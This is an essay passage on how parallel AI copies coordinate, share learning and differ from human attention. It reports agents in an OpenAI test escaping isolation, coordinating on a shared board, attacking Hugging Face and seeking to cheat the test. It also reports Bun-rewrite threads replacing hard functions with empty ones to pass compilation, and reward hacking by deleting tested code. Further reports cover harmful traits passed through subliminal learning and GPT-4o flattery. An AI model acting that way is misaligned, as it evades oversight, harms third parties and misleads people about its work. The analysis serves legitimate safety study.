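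Threads can also make conflicting assumptions. Suppose two threads each write half of a delivery program. One stores dates with the day first, and the other reads them with the month first. Each half passes its own tests, but the merged program schedules a March 4 delivery for April 3. A single programmer would probably have remembered which format they chose.

Vague instructions cause similar trouble. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that divides a question among sub-agents, which search the web in parallel. When the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one sub-agent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's research on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic found that each sub-agent needed a goal, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear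 limits on its task.

Even with good instructions, some context gets lost. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out that a single agent keeps its whole history in one place, while a team has to compress what it knows into messages. A thread might notice that a supplier's price list is two years old but report only the price, leaving the coordinator no reason to doubt it.

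The number of possible conversations also grows quickly. Among n threads there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten threads and 719,400 for 1,200. If one of the 1,200 coordinates and the rest report to it, there are only 1,199 connections, but reports of 500 tokens each would fill about 600,000 tokens of the coordinator's context window. Adding intermediate coordinators reduces how much each one has to read, but every layer summarizes the summaries below it, so each added layer loses more detail.

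### Ways of joining threads

Most current teams consist of separate agents that exchange text. Each agent has its own context window and receives the others' findings only through messages. Such a team can mix models from different companies, and people can read the messages. However, one agent's discovery often reaches another only after both have finished.

Threads can also read each other's unfinished text. In *Hogwild! Inference* (2025), Rodionov and colleagues ran several copies of one model with a shared key-value cache. When one copy writes a token, the others can attend to it as they choose their next tokens. The method adjusts position information so that the copies don't have to reprocess each other's text. Existing reasoning models could work this way without extra training, and they were prompted now and then to check whether they were duplicating work.

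*Group Think* (Hsu and colleagues, 2025) similarly has one model write several lines of reasoning at once, each visible to the others token by token. If two threads listing animals both begin with birds, one can switch to fish partway through, whereas two separate agents would discover the overlap only at the end. The extra threads can add little time, because a chip generating text for one user leaves most of its arithmetic units idle.

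Developers can also train a model to divide its own reasoning. In *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (2025), Pan and colleagues trained a small model to write a command that starts child threads, each with its own instructions. The children work in parallel and return short results, which the parent uses to continue. Only these results from the children's work enter the parent's context window, so it fills up more slowly. Because the training rewarded correct answers, the model could learn when splitting was worthwhile. Pan and colleagues tested the model on a number puzzle with many separate possibilities to search, which suits this approach particularly well.

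Threads might exchange internal states instead of words. In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), a trained network converts the keys and values of one model into a form that another model can use. Internal states can carry far more information than text, since one vector can hold thousands of times as many bits as a token. But people can't read what passes between the threads. A hidden chain of computation could also run from one thread to another, so a count of opaque serial depth would have to cover all the threads.

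### When a team beats a single agent

A team of AI agents built by Anthropic, with Claude Opus 4 directing sub-agents that ran the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, scored 90.2 percent higher than Opus 4 alone on the company's own test of research questions. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team answered it by dividing the companies among its sub-agents, while the single agent ran one search after another and failed. Running three to five sub-agents at once, each using several tools at once, also cut the time for complex questions by up to 90 percent.

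The team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a single agent used about four times as many, so the team used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web, token use explained 80 percent of the variation in Anthropic's results. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from doing more work, which a single agent can't always do because its context window fills up.

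Kim, Gu and colleagues removed this difference by giving one agent and teams of up to four the same total budget of reasoning steps. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of tasks. The table shows average success rates for a single agent, a team with a coordinator, and agents that worked without communicating.

| Task | One agent | Team with coordinator | Agents without contact |
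|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can study news and regulation, another company filings, and another the effects on operations, after which a coordinator combines their findings. Crafting a wall in Minecraft is a poor task to divide. A single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. In a team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third did the crafting. Their messages used up steps that they needed for the work.

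The financial and crafting tasks were almost equally complex by the study's measure, so complexity doesn't explain the contrast. Across all six tasks and every kind of team, the average change from using a team was −0.3 percent, but the results ranged from a 70 percent loss to an 81 percent gain.

The agents without contact probably did worse than they had to, because the system joined their outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote. The study also reports that they amplified errors 17-fold, compared with about fourfold for a team with a coordinator. The 17-fold figure estimates the extra work that coordination failures caused, not how often tasks failed. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

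Kim, Gu and colleagues found that adding agents tended to worsen results on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. Models have improved a lot since GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were among the newest in the study. If the rule still holds, a team with a fixed budget now helps on fewer of these tasks, though people also give newer models harder ones. The rule is rough, because the statistical model behind it explained only slightly more than a third of the variation in results not used to fit it. It did, however, predict the best arrangement of agents 87 percent of the time.

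Some developers train the coordinator for its job. The Chinese company Moonshot AI says its Kimi K2.5 model can direct up to 100 sub-agents through as many as 1,500 steps. The sub-agents' weights stay fixed during this training, which makes it easier to tell whether a failure came from how the coordinator divided the work. The company claims that, on work that divides well, these agents together produce better results than a single agent working in sequence, and do so 4.5 times as fast. If that figure came from runs with all 100 sub-agents, Amdahl's law would imply that about 79 percent of the original time was divisible. Tasks with long chains of dependent steps would gain less.

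In 1975, the computer scientist Fred Brooks observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because they all have to talk to one another. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looked for a similar effect among AI agents that build applications. The number of tokens per agent was lowest with about eight agents. In larger teams it rose, so total token use grew faster than the team. Eight agents is not necessarily the best number for speed or quality, so an operator might still use more to finish sooner.

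### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator wrote it in Zig, a programming language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and memory mistakes had caused many crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used an early version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, a language whose compiler catches many such mistakes. The work took 11 days in May 2026. He estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

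Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Another document recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. These documents gave every thread the same assumptions. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest.

About two minutes into the full run, the threads began to undo each other's work. They shared one copy of the project, and one Claude ran a command that set aside everyone's unsaved changes. Another restored them, and a third erased everything that wasn't saved. Sumner banned the commands. Giving each thread its own copy of the project would have filled the disk, so he divided the threads among four copies, with 16 threads in each.

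The threads wrote up to 1,300 lines of code a minute. By the end of the first day, the project had gained almost 800,000 lines, none of which worked yet. Most of the remaining ten days went into making the pieces fit together. Bun's original code was one large unit, and splitting it into about 100 parts revealed circular dependencies, in which two parts each needed the other. Fixing these exposed about 16,000 compiler errors. The system collected the errors in a file, grouped them by part, and divided them among 64 Claudes. They worked in groups of four, with one fixing errors, two reviewing the changes, and one applying the reviewers' suggestions.

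The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the reasoning of the Claude that wrote it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner chose this arrangement because he thinks a model that has written code is biased towards getting it accepted, as a person would be. All the Claudes were copies of one model, so some of their errors were probably correlated, but the reviewers still caught serious bugs in code that compiled. They also enforced new rules. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, some threads replaced difficult functions with empty ones, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. The problem stopped within hours.

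The threads also competed for the same machine, and adding more threads would not have helped with that. A single slow search could freeze the disk for minutes, and the machine ran out of space and crashed several times.

The task suited many threads unusually well because the old program already specified what each new file had to do. Bun's tests also didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, so the threads could check the merged result against about a million test conditions. Designing a new program of the same size would involve many more decisions that affect one another. The Rust version works in practice. Sumner writes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used it since June 17, and Willison (2026) found convincing signs of it in his own copy.

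### Coordination in the Hugging Face incident

The largest team formed without anyone planning it. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages on a shared board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days, or roughly 60 per agent. If every agent had written once to every other, there would have been over 1.4 million messages.

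A shared board replaces many separate conversations, because every agent can read the same post. But the agents still have to find the posts that matter. At 100 tokens each, 70,000 messages would come to seven million tokens, seven times what a million-token context window can hold.

In the first hours, most messages were questions and requests. As more agents joined, the messages mostly shared information and ideas, and agents with the same task sometimes formed small teams. One agent became the main coordinator. It divided the work into several projects, sent hundreds of assignments, and let other agents delegate further. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it.

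The agents developed rules for sharing equipment, including words for claiming ownership and for telling others to wait or stop. The rules didn't always work, and cooperation sometimes broke down into conflict. The coordinator complained about duplicated work. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chances at their own task but would give the others useful information. Others recruited volunteers for these experiments, sometimes applying a lot of pressure.

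Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several intermediate results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. But the group never achieved its main aim, a general way of cheating on the test, and the researchers couldn't determine how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Their counts are approximate because they had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material. The group also depended heavily on a few members. Activity fell sharply after many agents' runs ended on July 12, including those of all the attack's central coordinators, though a lack of useful results probably contributed.

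### Doing two things at once

People are bad at this kind of parallel work even when both tasks are simple. The psychologist Harold Pashler studied how people respond to two signals in quick succession, for example by saying whether a tone is high or low and then pressing a key to identify a letter on a screen. The closer together the signals are, the longer the second response takes. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

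Pashler's explanation is that people can perceive one signal while responding to another, but can choose only one response at a time. Suppose perceiving a signal takes 100 milliseconds, choosing a response 150, and making the movement 100. A person who hears the tone at time zero finishes choosing a response to it at 250 milliseconds. If the letter appears at 50 milliseconds, the person has perceived it by 150 but can't start choosing a key until 250, so the key press comes 450 milliseconds after the letter instead of 350.

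Experiments have supported a prediction of this account. If the letter is faint and takes 80 milliseconds longer to perceive, the key press is no later, because the extra perception happens during the wait, but if choosing the key takes 80 milliseconds longer, the key press is 80 milliseconds later. After a lot of practice, some people do two simple tasks at once with almost no delay. Psychologists disagree about whether practice removes the bottleneck or only makes it too short to notice.

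Separate copies of a model don't share a stage for choosing responses, so a thousand copies can make a thousand decisions at once. The bottleneck is then the coordinator, which writes one token at a time and has to decide between conflicting reports. Whether or not it has subjective experience, the coordinator is in the position of a manager reading memos rather than a person having many thoughts at once. A thread in *Hogwild! Inference* is in a stranger position, because it can attend to other threads' unfinished sentences as they are being written, while it writes its own.

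Hanson's emulations would also work as short-lived copies. He calls a copy a spur if it does one task for perhaps a few hours and then ends or retires to a much slower speed. An emulation who needs a contract checked could make a spur and receive its notes, but would never remember checking the contract, because Hanson assumes that merging the memories of two diverged brains would be too difficult. He suggests that a spur might regard its end much as people regard an evening they won't remember because they drank too much.

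A sub-agent's run also ends after it returns its results. Unlike a spur, it starts without the memories of the agent that sent it. It has only its instructions and what all the copies got from training, so it may need to be told why the contract matters, which a spur would already know.

### One mind or many

Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* that if the members of a collective become more tightly integrated, they may eventually form a single intellect. He doesn't say how much integration this would take, and philosophers disagree about what kind matters.

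One answer is that threads belong to one mind if they share what they know and remember. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines that he has 15 minutes left in a physics exam and divides his mind for ten of them. Each half tries a different way of solving the last problem, unaware of what the other is thinking. When they reunite, he remembers both calculations and writes up the better result. By this standard he has two streams of thought during those ten minutes and one afterwards. When a model splits its reasoning and merges it again, by contrast, the parent thread usually receives the child threads' results but not the reasoning that led to them.

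Bandwidth may matter too, since two threads can share only what they have time to send. The two halves of a human brain exchange information through about 200 million nerve fibers. Surgeons have cut these fibers in some patients to treat severe epilepsy. When experimenters showed a word only to the right half of such a patient's brain, the patient typically said they had seen nothing, yet their left hand could pick out the object the word named. In everyday life, the same patients mostly behave like one person. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1971 that such a patient may not have any whole number of minds. Threads that share only some of their keys and values could also lack a whole number of minds.

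Christine Korsgaard argues in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989) that people have to treat themselves as one agent because they have one body and must settle their conflicts in order to act. On this view, threads that disagree could still form one agent if they could reach decisions that all of them then carried out. The agents in the Hugging Face incident did this only some of the time. The Claudes that rewrote Bun did better, but largely because Sumner had set the rules. A company can also settle disputes and act on the outcome, but few people think this gives it a mind, so Korsgaard's test seems better suited to counting agents than minds.

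Closer integration also has a drawback, because threads that share everything can't check one another independently. Sumner's reviewers were useful partly because they hadn't read the reasoning behind the code. If they had shared the writer's keys and values, they would have seen the same argument that led the writer to its mistake.

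## Sharing what is learned between copies

Copies of a neural network can combine what they learn by averaging the changes in their weights, which people can't do. A surgeon who has mastered a new operation can demonstrate it and answer questions, but every colleague still has to practice it. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks this difference may soon make digital minds much more intelligent than people.

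### Hinton's argument

The argument grew out of a proposal for saving energy. Digital chips use a lot of energy to make every part behave predictably, so that a program gives the same result on any of them. Analog hardware can use less because it computes directly with physical quantities. For example, the current through a resistor equals the voltage times the conductance, so a single resistor can multiply an input by a weight. But no two analog devices are exactly alike. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that a network can learn to work around its own device's irregularities, though this ties the network to that device.

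In his 2022 paper *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Hinton called computation that is tied to particular hardware "mortal computation" because "it dies with the hardware", a line quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024). Brains are mortal in this sense because what a person knows depends on the connections in that person's brain. A digital network's weights are immortal in the sense that another computer can run them after the first one is gone.

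Mortal hardware also needs a different way to learn. Engineers usually train networks by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the output to calculate how much each weight contributed. This requires an accurate model of what every part of the network does, and nobody has one for an irregular analog device. Hinton's forward-forward algorithm instead uses two forward passes, in which each layer adjusts its weights to become more active on real data and less active on made-up data. According to downes.ca, the method was still at an early experimental stage.

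In a February 2026 interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, Hinton recalled becoming nervous in early 2023 at the idea that digital intelligence might simply be better than the brain's analog kind. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Different computers can run exactly the same digital network, so an operator can make thousands of identical copies.
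2. Each copy can study different data, and the copies can then average their weight changes, so that each gains from what all of them studied.
3. A brain's connection strengths are useful only in that brain, so people can't copy or average them.
4. People therefore have to teach one another, with the student learning to imitate the teacher's output, which is slow.
5. Digital networks can therefore acquire far more knowledge than any one person.

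He also argued that backpropagation scales much better than any learning method yet found for analog hardware.

Hinton has made much the same argument ever since. According to Nathan Gardels of Noema Magazine, Hinton said in the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* in February 2024 that this kind of sharing is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than a person. In the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* in June 2025, he said that averaging weights makes digital networks millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information. In another 2026 interview, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he estimated that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits.

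### A trillion bits and ten billion sentences

According to a talk summary in TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton compares this exchange with a spoken sentence, which he says contains about 100 bits. That figure is plausible because a 15-word sentence has around 90 characters, each carrying about one bit.

A trillion bits is then ten billion sentences, or 150 billion words. At the average silent reading speed of 238 words a minute, a person would need about 1,200 years to read them without a break. Stellar Moments reports a version in which the copies share only a billion bits, which would take a person a little over 14 months to read.

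However, the number of bits exchanged is a poor measure of how much the copies learn. Suppose one copy reads a 300-word page, which contains roughly 1,800 bits, and sends the others a change for each of its trillion weights. Any copy with the same starting weights could calculate the same change from the page. The trillion numbers therefore contain no information about the world that isn't on the page, even though they take up over 500 million times as many bits. Sending them does spare the other copies the work of reading the page, but that is a much smaller advantage than receiving ten billion new sentences.

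A network can also store only a limited amount of knowledge. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) estimated that language models can store about two bits of factual knowledge per weight. Training takes many thousands of exchanges, but a model with a trillion weights would be full after two if each exchange added a trillion bits of knowledge.

The comparison also understates how much a sentence can do. "The bridge is closed" contains very few bits, but it can change a driver's whole route because the driver already knows the roads. Most of GPT-4's information about history or medicine came from sentences written by people. Copying let many machines train on those sentences at the same time, but people had already done the slow work of putting their knowledge into words.

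### How copies combine what they learn

Digital hardware makes copying possible but doesn't guarantee that averaging will work. Hanson's brain emulations would also be digital, but he assumes that merging two that have diverged would be too difficult. Averaging works for neural networks largely because the copies start from the same weights and don't drift too far apart.

In the simplest method, the copies never drift apart at all. Each copy processes a different batch of text and uses backpropagation to calculate a gradient, which indicates how a small change in each weight would affect its errors. The copies then average their gradients and all make the same change. If w stands for the weights, g₁ to g_N for the gradients from N copies, and η for the step size,

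w_new = w − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)/N.

Suppose a weight is 0.50 and four copies, each processing its own batch of data, calculate changes of +0.03, +0.01, −0.02 and +0.02. The average is +0.01, so the weight becomes 0.51 in every copy. Apart from rounding, a single machine that processed all four batches in one step would get the same result, so the copies are more like one learner than four learners sharing what they know.

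A 16-bit change for each of a trillion weights comes to 2,000 GB, which would take 160 seconds to send over a connection of 100 gigabits a second. That is impractical after every training step if a step takes ten seconds. DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, lets each copy train alone for about 500 steps. The copies then average the changes in their weights and continue from the same new weights. In our example, they would spend about 3 percent of the time communicating. With eight groups of machines, the method matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication, though the models in the experiments were small.

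Developers can also train models separately and merge them only once, at the end. In *Model Soups*, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) averaged the weights of several versions of an image model, each trained from the same starting weights with different settings. The averaged model was often more accurate than the best single version.

Merging copies that have learned different skills is harder. If learning tax law raised a weight by 0.04 and learning chess lowered it by 0.04, averaging returns the weight to its original value, which may damage both skills. Averaging can also weaken a skill when the changes don't conflict. If only one copy in ten learned chess, the average keeps only a tenth of that copy's change. Some merging methods therefore drop small changes and resolve conflicts over whether a weight should rise or fall before combining the rest, but the skills can still interfere with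 each other.

Averaging the weights of two networks usually fails completely if they started from different random weights. One network might detect curves with its first unit and straight lines with its second, while the other does the reverse. Both work equally well, but their average has two units that each respond partly to curves and partly to lines. Two brains would have the same problem even if surgeons could read and change every connection, because no neuron in one person's brain has an exact counterpart in another's.

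Distillation avoids this problem because it trains one network, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher. *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation in Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) traces the method to a paper by Hinton and his co-authors, and says it uses much richer information than earlier methods that transferred knowledge through labeled data. A teacher might give a photo a 90 percent chance of showing a wolf, 9 percent of showing a husky and almost none of showing a canoe. The student learns that wolves look like huskies, which the label "wolf" alone would not have taught it. Hinton sees human teaching as a kind of distillation, with the listener learning to predict the speaker's words.

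| Method | What the copies share | When they share it | Same starting weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient averaging | A proposed change to each weight | Every training step | Yes |
| DiLoCo | The total change to each weight | About every 500 steps | Yes |
| Merging | Finished weights | Once, after training | Usually |
| Distillation | Outputs | Whenever a student trains | No |

### Subliminal learning

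Distillation between copies can transfer more than the text appears to contain. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any list that contained something other than numbers and trained a second copy of the same model on the rest. The second copy named the owl as its favorite animal about 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards.

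Harmful traits spread the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher that gave harmful answers, then removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists. A student trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to nearly 10 percent of open-ended questions, while students of ordinary teachers almost never did.

The effect usually disappeared when the teacher and student came from different models, so it probably depended on shared starting weights rather than on a message that any reader could decode from the numbers. The change that made the teacher favor owls also slightly changed which numbers it wrote. When a student with the same starting weights learned to write such numbers, its weights moved in a similar direction, and it came to favor owls too. Cloud and colleagues proved that, under simplified conditions, a small enough step towards imitating the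 teacher on any input can't move the student away from the teacher overall.

They also showed the effect in a small network for recognizing handwritten digits. The student was trained only to match some extra outputs of the teacher, unrelated to digits, on images of random noise. It still recognized more than half of real digits correctly.

This complicates Hinton's contrast between sharing weights and sharing language. The student model learned something from lists of numbers that no person could have learned from them. But it had to train on the lists, because the preference didn't transfer when the researchers put them in a model's prompt instead.

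### Whether more copies mean more learning

Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, questioned Hinton's claims about parallelism and backpropagation in a 2023 blog post, *Mortal Komputation*. There are good reasons to doubt that either advantage is as large as it sounds.

A thousand copies don't learn a thousand times as fast as one, because training is partly a serial process. Each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Extra copies make each step more accurate by averaging out the peculiarities of individual texts, but beyond a certain point, the step is accurate enough that more data barely improves it. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues (2018) described this with the approximation

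S = S_min(1 + B_c/B),

where S is the number of steps needed to reach a given performance, S_min is the smallest possible number, B is the amount of data per step, and B_c is the amount at which returns start to diminish sharply. Suppose B_c is the amount that 1,000 copies can process in one step. Compared with a single copy, 100 copies then learn about 91 times as fast, 1,000 copies about 500 times, and 10,000 copies only about 910 times. No number of copies could exceed 1,001 times. This is the same kind of limit as in Amdahl's law.

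In Hinton's defense, B_c can be millions of tokens for a large language model, so thousands of chips can usefully train together. Even the 500-fold gain in this example has no human counterpart, because if a thousand people each read a different book, each of them learns from only one.

The claim about backpropagation is harder to assess because, as Hinton says, nobody knows how the brain learns. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* notes that brain-inspired learning methods often can't compete with backpropagation on digital chips, but the methods researchers have invented so far may be much worse than the brain's own.

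People also learn from far fewer examples. By a common estimate, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. A training set of 15 trillion tokens contains about 11 trillion words, over 100,000 times as many. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the child also learns from sights, sounds and touch, but no current language model could learn to converse nearly as well from only the words the child hears.

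Hinton replies that brains and models solve different problems. In the StarTalk interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he estimated that a brain has about 100 trillion connections and a life lasts about two billion seconds. That is 50,000 connections per second of experience, so a brain has to learn as much as possible from each second. Large language models have at most about a trillion connections and thousands of times more experience, so they have to pack a lot of knowledge into relatively few connections, which backpropagation does very well.

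This is a reasonable defense of backpropagation, but it weakens the argument from sharing. If a model needs thousands of texts to learn what a person could learn from a few, part of the advantage of having thousands of copies only makes up for slow learning. The copies can still learn far more than a person about subjects with plenty of text, such as popular programming languages. But additional copies have nothing new to study when there are only a few examples, as with a new disease that has affected six patients.

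### What copies share while they work

Deployed copies of a model normally keep the same weights until the next release, so if a user teaches one copy a better way to organize a spreadsheet, the others don't learn it. A critic on the Korean news site OhmyNews argues that Hinton's description misleads the public on this point. The critic explains that chatbots seem to learn during a conversation because the surrounding program stores earlier messages and adds them to the text the model reads.

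The critic also makes a weaker objection, that copies in different data centers might need to change the same weight in opposite directions. Such conflicts occur at every step of ordinary training, and averaging handles them. They become a serious problem only when copies train apart for a long time. The more practical obstacle is that someone has to decide which conversations contain something worth learning, turn them into training material, and check the new weights before release.

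Copies of a model can share what they learn by writing notes. An agent that discovers that a company's test server restarts at noon can record this in a file, and every other agent can read it before starting work. People also share knowledge in words, but models read them much faster. Because the copies have the same weights, the operator can also store the attention keys and values for the note once and reuse them for many copies.

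Notes have some advantages over weight changes. People can read, correct and delete them, and a model from another company can use them. But each note takes up space in the context window, and reading a description of a skill doesn't always produce the skill. For example, a file about how to play chess well won't make a weak player strong, whether the player is a person or a model.

Continual learning would let a model keep updating its weights as it works. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. A network uses the same weights for many skills, and a gradient calculated from Italian lessons doesn't account for how a change will damage the network's ability to do algebra. Developers can prevent some of the damage by mixing old material into the new training data, but then even a small update requires more computation.

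*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) shows on a small scale why it is difficult to add knowledge to a model through training. A model read a passage, wrote its own study notes and trained on them. It then answered 47 percent of questions about the passage correctly without access to it, compared with 33.5 percent when it trained only on the original text. But as it learned more passages this way, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

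A network can also gradually lose its ability to learn anything new. Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks that each required telling two kinds of images apart. Accuracy fell from about 89 percent on early tasks to 77 percent by the 2,000th. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly gives new random weights to a few units that contribute little.

Continual learning is still mainly a research goal in late 2026. Sutton said in September 2025 that AI does not yet have it (China Daily, *AI is entering its 'era of experience'*, 2025). He has since cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The image experiments don't justify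 that much optimism. They mostly tested whether a network could keep learning, which it can do while forgetting what it learned before, and they used networks that were tiny compared with language models.

If continual learning works, it could make Hinton's kind of sharing harder. Copies that each learn from different users for months would diverge, and merging them would risk the interference that occurs between separately trained models. Operators could limit the divergence by merging the copies every night, or they could keep the copies separate, in which case each copy's lessons would stay with that copy, as they do with people.

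### When one copy's mistake becomes every copy's

During training, all copies can already gain a skill from one copy's experience. In reinforcement learning, many copies attempt the same programming task, and those that pass an automatic test receive a reward. If one copy finds an unusual way to fix a bug, the training program raises the probability of the steps it took. After enough updates, every copy tends to use the method, without any copy having to explain it to another.

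The same procedure spreads bad habits. Suppose the copy passed the test by deleting the faulty code that the test would have caught. It gets the same reward, so the update to the shared weights makes deleting code more likely. When one person in a company cheats this way, colleagues who learned their trade elsewhere may notice and object, but copies with the new weights all have the same tendency, including any that the company uses as reviewers.

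A related failure occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter people and agree with them too readily. OpenAI later said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The flaw reached users everywhere almost at once. Within days, OpenAI began restoring earlier weights, which removed the new flattery from every copy, along with anything useful the update had taught them.

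## Working without fatigue, sleep or boredom, and with a different kind of attention

A language model uses the same weights for its ten-thousandth answer of the day as for its first. If a hospital sends it 10,000 X-ray reports as separate requests, nothing carries over from the earlier reports to make it less accurate on the last. A person who spent two minutes on each report would need more than eight working weeks, with breaks and sleep in between. Within one long task, however, everything the model has read and written accumulates in its context window, and its accuracy can fall.

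### What tires people

In the Second World War, British radar operators often missed submarines late in a watch. To find out why, the psychologist Norman Mackworth ran experiments, published in 1948, in which people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face, one step per second. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps at once, which happened twelve times each half hour. They missed about 15 percent of these jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. The decline mostly disappeared when the experimenter told people whether they had caught each jump. This suggests that people without this feedback could still do the task but had stopped giving it their full attention.

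Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013 that the feeling of effort tracks opportunity cost, the value of whatever else the mind could be doing. People can always daydream, for example. As *Feeling the force* explains, a hard memory task leaves less room for daydreaming than an easy one, so it should feel more tiring. If the reward for a task is fixed, continuing for hours becomes less and less worthwhile, and people reduce their effort. On this view, fatigue is useful because it keeps a person from putting all their effort into a task that is no longer worth it.

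Other researchers look for a physical cause of mental fatigue. Möller (2022), in *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance*, discusses an experiment by Wiehler and colleagues in which people worked all day on either hard or easy tasks. The hard-task group had more glutamate, a chemical neurons use for signaling, in the lateral prefrontal cortex, an area important for self-control. Glutamate levels in a visual area didn't differ between the groups. Too much glutamate outside cells can be toxic, so people may avoid demanding work until the brain has cleared the surplus. However, the scanner measured total glutamate, nearly all of which is normally inside cells, so the evidence for a harmful build-up is indirect.

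These explanations could both be right. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* combines several such explanations and adds that the parts of the brain doing the effortful work may weaken with use. *When do we experience effort?*, however, rejects every account that treats effort as a signal of costs.

A language model has nothing like a chemical build-up. Its chips heat up, but the cooling system removes the heat. Running the model has an opportunity cost for the operator, who could use the chips for something else. That cost affects the model's behavior only if the operator mentions a limit in the prompt or the developers penalize long answers in training.

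### What sleep and boredom do

People do some of their learning while they sleep. After a rat runs through a maze, cells in its hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms new memories, fire again in the same order while it sleeps. Many researchers think this replay helps store new memories in more lasting connections elsewhere in the brain, a process called consolidation.

In 2003, Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli proposed that sleep also serves to weaken most synapses, the connections between neurons, while sparing the strongest, so that important memories stand out. Learning during the day mostly strengthens synapses. Strong synapses use more energy and space, and if they only ever got stronger, there would soon be little room for new learning. In 2017, their group reported that the contact areas of synapses in mouse cortex were about 18 percent smaller after sleep than after waking, with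 the largest ones mostly unchanged. Other experiments have found synapses that grow during sleep, so sleep may strengthen some synapses while weakening others.

A deployed model has nothing to consolidate, because using it doesn't change its weights. Training has rough counterparts to both ideas. Mixing old material into the training data resembles replay. Weight decay, a common technique, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it continues to help.

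Boredom may help people decide when to stop. Suppose a berry picker gets 20 berries a minute from a full bush and fewer as it empties, while the whole field yields an average of 12 a minute, including walking time. The picker should leave each bush when its yield drops to 12 a minute, even if berries remain. The ecologist Eric Charnov published this rule for foraging animals in 1976, and several psychologists think boredom plays a similar role in mental work. The urge to escape boredom can be strong. In a 2014 study by the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues, 18 of 42 people who spent 15 minutes alone with their thoughts gave themselves an electric shock, although they had said earlier that they would pay to avoid one.

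A model can write that an approach isn't working and try another, and training on problems with checkable answers rewards it for switching at the right moment. But doing the same thing 50 times doesn't build up discomfort that would push it to switch. Repetition can even make it more likely to keep going, because a network trained to predict text tends to continue patterns already in the text.

### Four items and a million tokens

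People can hold about four items in mind at once. The psychologist Nelson Cowan reached this estimate in 2001 by reviewing experiments in which people couldn't rehearse or group the items. An item can have several parts, however. The letters FBICIAUSA are three items to someone who recognizes FBI, CIA and USA, and nine to someone who doesn't. Psychologists disagree about whether the limit has a purpose. One suggestion is that a small set is easier to compare and combine, because four items form only six pairs while a hundred form 4,950.

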